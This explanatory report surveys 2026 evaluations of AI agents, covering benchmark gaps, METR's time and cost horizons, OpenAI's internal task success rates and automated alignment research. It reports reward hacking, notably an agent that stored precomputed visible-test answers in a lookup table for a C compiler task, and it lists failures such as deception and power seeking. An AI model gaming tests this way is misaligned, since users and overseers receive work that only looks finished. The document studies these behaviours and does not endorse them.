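The parts of a program also have to work together, and tests of each part may not show whether they do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents receive a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the same features work in combination, as the specification also requires.

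Nearly all the agents' programs scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for each type of query. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces couldn't share information when a query combined several features.

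Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21), because some small programs have features that interact in complicated ways and some large ones divide easily into parts.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns a high score without doing what the user wanted. They found that deliberate cheating was rare. The clearest case came from a task to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible tests through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43%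 of the hidden ones. The search program chose between versions using only the visible score, so it kept the one with the table.

The contrast with MirrorCode probably comes partly from the amount of feedback. SpecBench tasks have 59 visible tests on average, while MirrorCode programs have hundreds to thousands of tests, most of them visible. A MirrorCode agent can also try any combination of features on the original program and see what should happen, but a SpecBench agent has only the written specification.

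To find out whether better feedback would help, Zhao and colleagues gave agents more visible tests that combined features and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They conclude that more tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the information, but can backfire when the combinations of features are hard to get right.

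This is close to a controlled experiment on mid-task feedback, but the gap is an ambiguous measure of the feedback's effect. It can shrink because agents pass more hidden tests or because the new visible tests are harder and lower the visible score. The change in the hidden-test pass rate would show more directly whether the extra feedback led to better programs.

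## METR's November 2026 tests of long, costly and judgement-heavy tasks

The agents in MirrorCode and SpecBench could run tests at any time, and a program checked whether they had succeeded. METR went beyond such tasks in an update published on 20 November 2026, in which Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming.

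### Why METR needed longer tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its previous suite, Time Horizon 1.1, as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents failed few of its tasks. In the same month, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which was two months older. But Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks left for setting an upper limit. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

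The time-horizon formula shows where the trouble comes from. With the slope used in earlier examples (β = 0.86), agents with very different horizons should have the following success rates on an eight-hour task:

| 50% time horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 40% |
| 12 hours | 59% |
| 24 hours | 72% |
| 66 hours | 86% |

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of them took exactly eight hours, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would solve about 18 and one with a 24-hour horizon about 22. Each count has a standard error of nearly 3 tasks, so METR could easily mistake one agent for the other. Running each task more often wouldn't help much, because an agent usually succeeds on all its attempts at a task or fails on all of them.

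Longer tasks are most useful for measuring the strongest agents. If an agent's horizon doubles from 66 to 132 hours, its success rate under the formula rises by 6 percentage points on eight-hour tasks but by 15 points on 80-hour tasks.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical example is debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Rebuilding a large program is manageable for agents partly because many of the commands in a toolkit like gotree can be built one at a time. METR's long tasks can't be divided this way, so a horizon measured on them should be shorter than one measured on MirrorCode, even if the agent can check its work equally well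 on both.

### Human times for tasks that take weeks

In Time Horizon 1.1, most task lengths come from timing people. METR's contractors average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Longer tasks are very expensive to time. Timing three people on a 200-hour task at $150 an hour would cost $90,000. On the older suites with the longer tasks, about half of the attempts failed. At that rate, if failed attempts took as much work as successful ones, getting three successful attempts would cost $180,000.

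According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, which are much cheaper to obtain than measured times. An error of the same factor in every estimate would not affect the trend over time, but an error that grows with task length would distort it. For example, if the estimates are right for 10-hour tasks but double the true length for 100-hour tasks, an agent whose time horizon appears to rise from 10 to 100 hours has risen only from 10 to 50. At an apparent doubling time of four months, that rise took a little over 13 months, so the true doubling time was about 5.7 months.

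Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated about seven months for the whole period since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in the most recent models at the time.

A new suite also makes it harder to compare new agents with old ones. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR left out the other 19 because some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been far from the best models when they were released. If METR measures new agents on new tasks and old agents only on old ones, a jump between their results could come from the tasks.

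### Research in which every check costs money

Some tasks have an exact, automatic score that is expensive to get. The obvious example in AI research is training a model, where a program can measure precisely how good the result is, but only after the agent has used expensive computers.

METR measured this kind of work in a separate study before the November update, using a measure called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. The costs include human labour, computing power for experiments and running the agent.

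The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors said most of that time went to ideas that didn't work.

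Six AI models then worked on the problem independently. They started from record number 78, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR checked them carefully. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

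At $2,500 per 1%, a person who spent $3,300 would gain about 1.3%. The $3,300 horizon is probably Opus 4.8's, since GPT-5.5 gained only about 1%. If so, Opus 4.8 made most of its progress with the first $3,300, and spending up to another $6,700 added only about 0.2%. A person who spent the full $10,000 would have gained about 4%.

A gain of 1% to 1.5% is equivalent to 16 to 24 hours of human work. Greenblatt saw similarly small gains in his trial on an already well-optimised AI research system. Agents did far better on gotree, where checks were almost free and the task didn't depend on new ideas.

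Measurement noise is another obstacle. Suppose the speed of a training program varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1%. An agent that tries 40 useless changes, runs each one once and keeps the fastest will, on average, appear to have found a gain of about 2%. To be reasonably sure of a true 1% gain, it would need about eight runs each of the old and new versions, and for a 0.5% gain, about 32 of each. Feedback from a single run is quick and exact but can still mislead the agent, and the false gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 fit this pattern.

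The human cost is the weakest number in the study, and METR stresses that it is very uncertain. The horizon depends heavily on it, because the horizon is the point where the human and agent lines cross. If a 1% gain cost a person $5,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would more than double, to around $7,000, with no change in what the agent did. The human figure may be too low for a fair comparison if it reflects earlier steps, when improvements were easier, because the agents started from a version that 78 records had already improved.

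The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. That assessment is more favourable than the speed gains imply, and it suggests the agents were short of good ideas rather than unable to write usable code.

The study can't show how much the cost of checking contributed to the agents' poor results, because the task was also hard and well explored. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same starting program but charge them different prices for a training run. If agents with free runs made much more progress, the price of feedback would be the main obstacle. The Decoder says that in METR's earlier tests, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder. Those tests can't separate the effects of cost and difficulty either, because the two rose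 together.

### Designing an evaluation

Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because an evaluation can run without errors and still be useless. Suppose an agent has to design a test of whether AI models admit their mistakes. It writes 200 cases and a working scoring program, but every case includes a sentence such as "be honest if you made an error", so almost any model will pass. Running the code wouldn't reveal this problem, but someone who knows what the researchers want to learn would notice it after reading a few cases.

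METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are now, in METR's words, "borderline above the bar", while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

These two statements can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR. A design might be competent enough to pass as professional work and still not be something METR would want to run. Similarly, the maintainers who reviewed agents' code rated some patches as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable and still rejected them. The rating of the designs and the verdict on their usefulness could also come from different judgements. METR's own wording, which places the best models near the bar, is the safer guide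 to their level, because a count of "not one" depends on how many designs there were.

Newsroom America doesn't report how many designs the researchers scored. If they scored 20 and found none useful, the agents' true success rate could still be as high as 14%. With 100 designs, the upper limit would be about 3%.

The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task. Experts often reject competent human work. Maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had once merged. If METR's researchers judged one in five human designs useful, they would find none useful in a set of ten about 11% of the time. The strongest comparison would have the same researchers grade a mix of human and model designs without knowing who wrote each one.

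### Scoring philosophical arguments

In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. An agent can't run an argument to see whether it works, and the error may be a word that changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. This task isolates judgement better than designing an evaluation does, because a weak evaluation might result from poor planning, careless code or giving up early. Judging an argument someone else has written requires far less planning, coding and persistence.

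Any score for this task has to rest on human opinion. A common approach is to measure how closely a model's ratings follow the average rating of several experts. A model that disagrees with those experts then loses points even where other experts would agree with it. Experts don't agree perfectly either, so the fair human comparison is how well one expert's ratings predict the average of the others. If a single expert has a correlation of 0.6 with the rest, a model at 0.5 is close to human performance, even though 0.5 is well below a perfect score of 1.

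The ability to grade arguments also matters for training. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning needs a clear reward, which is hard to supply for work such as picking a new research direction. A model that graded arguments as well as experts could supply that reward, and developers could then train other models on work that currently needs human judgement. Models still grade worse than people, so training on their scores would also teach some of their mistakes.

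### Whether the gap is shrinking

Compared with the human standard for evaluation design, models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in about a year. For philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports only that the models did worse than people, not whether they had improved.

Models can approach the human standard on judgement tasks while falling further behind their own performance in programming. If an agent's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. With the slope used above, that raises success on tasks of a fixed length from 14% to 50%, which might also be described as going from clearly below a bar to borderline. The year's progress on evaluation design could therefore have been as fast as progress in programming, but from a lower starting point. It could also have been much slower, because a rating such as "borderline" can't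 be converted into hours.

Other evidence suggests that gains in programming don't carry over automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't focused recent reinforcement learning on that set-up. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

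Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Small samples are one likely reason. Suppose graders rate designs from 1 to 5, ratings of the same model's designs have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each generation of models produces ten designs. The difference between two generations' averages then has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so an improvement must be close to a full point to be distinguishable from chance. Each extra design takes an expert's time, whereas an automatically scored suite can include hundreds of runs for each model.

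Graders' standards may also change over time. Researchers who have seen a year of improving designs may demand more than they did at the start, which would hide some of the progress. Or they may get used to the models' style and grade it more kindly. Grading old and new designs together, without labels showing which is which, would remove most of this problem, though it would double the experts' work.

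### The cost of measuring stronger agents

Automatically scored evaluations also need human work. For a normal time-horizon evaluation, METR first adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs each task in the main set six times, about a thousand runs in total, and checks whether each model had a large enough token budget. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to look for runs in which the agent may have scored by cheating, and several reviewers decide how to score the suspicious ones. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR's list of recent models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

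Longer tasks add to this work because each run leaves a longer record to inspect, and they also need larger budgets. If each run cost as much as the 19-day MirrorCode attempt ($2,600), six runs on each of 31 long tasks would cost about $480,000 for one model. A smaller budget might stop the agent before it finished, and the result would then understate its ability.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he said a fuller understanding would need much more work. Naam, who thinks benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work, credits METR with trying to close the gap between the two.

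People disagree about what the gap between checkable and real work means for AI research. Earlier in November, METR published a heavily redacted study which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That claim is compatible with the weak results on evaluation design. Suppose 55% of the work in a research project is easy to check, agents make that part ten times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.055 = 0.505 of its original time, so it goes about twice as fast. Even if agents did the easy-to-check part instantly, the project would go only about 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% would still take people as long as before.

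## Success rates on real research work inside AI companies

METR chose the tasks for its November tests, whereas OpenAI reported that month on how often coding agents finish research work that its own staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

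### What counts as a task and a success

The tasks come from researchers' everyday use of coding agents, so nobody selected them for being gradable by a program. They are still a selected group, because researchers handed over only the tasks they thought worth delegating. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents rarely did high-level planning. The success rates therefore provide little evidence about the work that researchers keep for themselves.

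OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This could raise or lower the success rate. For example, if agents succeed on 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and the easier kind grows from a fifth of delegated tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. But if researchers respond to better agents by delegating harder work, the rate understates the improvement. Running October's agents on a sample of March's tasks would remove this problem.

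The task lengths are estimated, not measured, and they depend heavily on whose working time is being estimated. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a three-hour task at OpenAI could be far longer by METR's standard, which is the time a newcomer needs. Applying the gap METR found between contractors and the maintainers of its own code would turn three hours into 15 to 54 hours.

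OpenAI also describes its success rates as estimates, and different judges would make different errors. The researcher who requested the work knows its purpose but may not discover a fault until weeks later. A language model can grade thousands of tasks from session records, but it may count a task as finished even though the researcher redid it the next day.

The condition "without human intervention" excludes many successful tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports from the September data that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If agents finished 20% of such tasks alone in that period, they finished more than 40% in total, with or without help. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the September share can't be applied directly to the November rates.

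### Why communication ranks above software

Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. The figures for monitoring and launching training runs and for inference code come from OpenAI's post, and those for technical questions and building environments come from iXBT. The figures for the three broader categories cover August to October and come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

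| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models for users) | 25% |

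The four kinds of work in the table that mostly involve reading and reporting all rank above the four that involve building or changing something. If success depended mainly on automatic checks, software should instead be near the top and communication near the bottom, because no program can settle whether a summary is clear.

One possible reason is that a flawed report is more likely to pass as a success than a flawed program. A summary of an experiment counts as finished if its reader accepts it, and a busy reader may miss a mistake, whereas faulty serving code is likely to break something. Success rates for monitoring can also mislead, because most checks may find nothing wrong. If nine training runs in ten are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 90% of the time but misses every failure.

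Researchers may also delegate different parts of each kind of work. Someone writing a paper might ask an agent to summarise last week's results but write the central argument themselves, and both tasks count as communication. If the same person trusts agents with code, they may delegate difficult programming jobs as well as easy ones. The 69% would then apply to the easy part of communication and the 25% to a much broader range of software work.

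Task length could explain part of the ranking if the breakdown mixes short and long tasks. With the slope from the earlier examples (β = 0.86), the time-horizon formula predicts a fall from 69% to 43% when tasks become 3.5 times as long. Infrastructure jobs could easily be that much longer than messages and summaries. A fall from 79% to 25% would require tasks about 17 times as long, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap between monitoring and inference code.

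The size of the code base is a plausible reason for the low figure on inference code. Serving software has to run on many machines and fit with a lot of existing code, and Greenblatt had already named programs of this kind as harder to improve step by step. Whether a change works may depend on how the system behaves under heavy use, which takes far more resources to test than running one command in gotree. The tasks labeled "software" in OpenAI's table therefore aren't necessarily easy to verify, and the ranking is compatible with a large benefit from mid-task feedback.

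Comparing the two kinds of work on training runs is more informative because both involve the same systems. Agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of launching tasks. An agent that launches a run with a wrong setting wastes expensive computing time and may not learn of the mistake for hours, while an agent that misreads a log can read it again. Expensive mistakes and slow feedback would produce this gap, but so would a lenient standard for monitoring. OpenAI could test these explanations by having researchers grade a random sample from each category against written criteria and by comparing only tasks of similar length.

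### Naam's case that the gap is widening

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data to argue that benchmarks badly mislead people about AI research. He estimates that agents can finish tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, and nine minutes at Google, 80% of the time. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Naam's OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

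He compares these lengths with a projection from benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score, and among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with every five extra points. The projected horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the observed length, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the observed length. The original version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, overestimated the real lengths by a factor of more than 100.

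Part of the 33-fold gap comes from which humans are used for comparison. Naam notes that METR's human times may be up to ten times those of an expert in the field. Removing a factor of ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold, so he is right that the gap is more than tenfold, but the part that needs another explanation is fairly small. The projection also goes beyond what METR has measured. The longest 80% horizon on the chart he uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, and that is 15 times his OpenAI figure.

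Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its current size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 index points at five points per doubling. OpenAI's internal version of the index has been rising by 16.4 points a year, according to iXBT, so real work would be about 18 months behind the projection. If real work improved at the same rate as the index, the delay would stay at 18 months. Naam argues that the delay is getting longer, because OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He has no such evidence for Google, whose chart covers a single period.

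OpenAI's two published ranges allow a rough check. The midpoints of the ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Drawing the time-horizon formula through the two success rates gives:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| Length at 50% success | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Length at 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

The length of tasks that agents finish half the time doubled about every five months, a little slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's chart. The length of tasks they finish 80% of the time would take about a year and a half to double. By this check, Naam's claim holds at the 80% success rate but is much weaker at 50%.

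The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far outside its range. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the task length at 80% success would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the length at 50% would hardly change. Naam's estimate may be more stable because he uses a more detailed monthly series, but any estimate at 80% success depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

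The 80% length, meaning the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, also depends on failures unrelated to length. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever their length, because the instructions are unusable or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.86, this cuts the 80% length to a fifth but shortens the 50% length by only a third. Benchmark developers remove such tasks when they find them, so an agent's 80% length can be much longer on a benchmark than on a company's real work, even if its ability is the same on both. Naam's adjustment tries to remove this effect, which is right for measuring ability. The lower, unadjusted figure is more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate, because ambiguous requests are part of the job.

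### METR's finding at Anthropic

After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR published a redacted study on 5 November. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. In passages that the blog thezvi quotes, METR says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

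The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which METR calls very uncertain, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the earlier pace is set at 1, AI would have added about 0.7 to it and everything else about 0.2.

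According to METR, the estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration. The estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the best models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. OpenAI's figures give some support to the catching-up explanation, because its rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 is only 17% above Epoch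 AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. However, the two periods overlap, which would hide part of any acceleration.

Employees' own estimates suggest far larger gains than the index does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

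Counts of code are less subjective. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that, if each line is as good and concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality may not hold, since maintainers often reject agents' working code for being verbose or fitting poorly into a project.

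Readers can't check most of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR could still state its conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

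The redactions don't all favour the company's public position. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published more. The 1.9 figure deserves more weight than a company's own claim because outsiders with unusual access examined the data, but less than a result other researchers could reproduce.

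### From task success to overall speed

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, rather than by working fully autonomously. A task counts as a failure in OpenAI's November success rates if a person has to step in, even when the agent did most of the work. So a company could double its research pace while agents finish fewer than half of such tasks alone.

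A simple model shows how. Suppose a task would take a researcher T hours. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes d hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the researcher does the whole task by hand. The expected human time is:

d + (1 − p) × T

For a six-hour task with p = 35% and d = 0.5 hours, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. If a failed attempt leaves enough usable work to halve the remaining time, the same 35% success rate gives an expected time of 0.5 + 0.65 × 3 = 2.45 hours, a speed-up of about 2.4 times.

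If failed attempts are useless, delegation saves no time once explaining and checking take more than 2.1 hours (35% of six hours). TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes hand over apparently finished work with mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. These failures are time-consuming because the researcher has to find the mistake before fixing it.

Checking becomes a bigger constraint when researchers run many agents at once. OpenAI (2026) put the median researcher's agent use at more than $600 a day at list prices by mid-August, and by October it was $2,400. iXBT reports that agents now run the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day. If each eight hours of agent work took half an hour to review, a researcher would spend almost three hours a day reviewing. OpenAI also recorded more experiments per researcher, but computing power grew at the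 same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, a team making that trade would have to expect each remaining person to produce at least 1.7 times as much with agents as without. This rough estimate of the overall benefit is close to METR's figure for Anthropic, but it relies on the same kind of self-assessment that METR distrusts.

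Some parts of research have sped up much less than others. OpenAI's specialists said people still supplied most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models, and its safety and post-training researchers said people supplied all the main ones. Staff also thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, although one pre-training researcher doubted this advantage would last. If such decisions limit a project's pace, agents that finish more tasks will help less than their success rates suggest. But even unreliable agents can speed up a project a great deal if the limit is how many experiments people can set up and run.

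## Trials of agents on alignment and open-ended AI research

OpenAI's success rates mix many kinds of work and depend on what its researchers chose to delegate. In four trials from 2026, people instead gave agents a research problem to work on, often for days. Three trials concerned alignment or safety research, and the fourth used two questions from unpublished machine-learning papers.

| Trial | Who chose the question | Who defined success | How agents could check their work | Who judged the result |
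|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten alignment failures | The researchers running the trial | The same researchers, using public benchmarks | A score after every attempt | Programs, with language models grading some answers |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The researchers running the trial | The same researchers, using one number | A score as often as they liked | A program |
| Small safety projects | Ryan Greenblatt | Greenblatt | Unreliably, since they sometimes took poor work for good | Greenblatt |
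| Two unpublished papers | The papers' authors | The trial's organisers, using a conference's reviewing standard | Comments from AI reviewers | The papers' authors |

The table lists the trials roughly from the clearest success criteria to the vaguest, and the agents did better in the first two than in the last two. But the trials also differed in models, budgets and tasks, so this pattern is only suggestive.

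### Ten alignment failures with public benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that make a language model behave better. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
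| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
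| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

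gap closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives lower scores for uneven results. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary mean is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

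After each attempt, the agents saw the combined score, the result on each benchmark, and whether the model had passed the capability check. They could also read one another's results and code on a shared forum. They never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues did not tell them about an additional held-out benchmark. The forum seems to have helped, since the agents closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy with it and 17.1% without it, although each figure comes from a single run.

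The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the original model every time. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to nearly all tests with Petri, an automated tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so much of the success depended on people having picked several good benchmarks beforehand.

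The agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used an existing approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Careful tuning helps more than new ideas on a well-studied problem that can be scored quickly, which affects what the trial can show about research ability.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average), had written a paper on one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained the model with it three times, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

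The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

Anthropic describes the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a division of labour, in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. Its main reason is that the researchers, unlike the agents, couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The comparison therefore measures the value of feedback as well as the quality of the ideas. The agents needed more than six hours to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that their early proposals were usually worse. Giving the researchers the same scoring program, or giving the agents one attempt each, would show how much of the agents' advantage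 came from feedback.

The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while humans contributed about four ideas per failure. Keeping the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the result, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might have done better with more time and resources.

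The most quoted numbers also exaggerate the difference between the agents and human researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the proposals of six researchers averaged 20%. This compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Anthropic says that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that one researcher closed about two thirds of the gap without any feedback.

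The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, while each agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 plus computing, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

In another test, agents started each of 30 new runs from one of the human ideas and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well. Chen and colleagues infer that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. They don't claim that human ideas are useless, because the agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature.

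### Limits of a quick score

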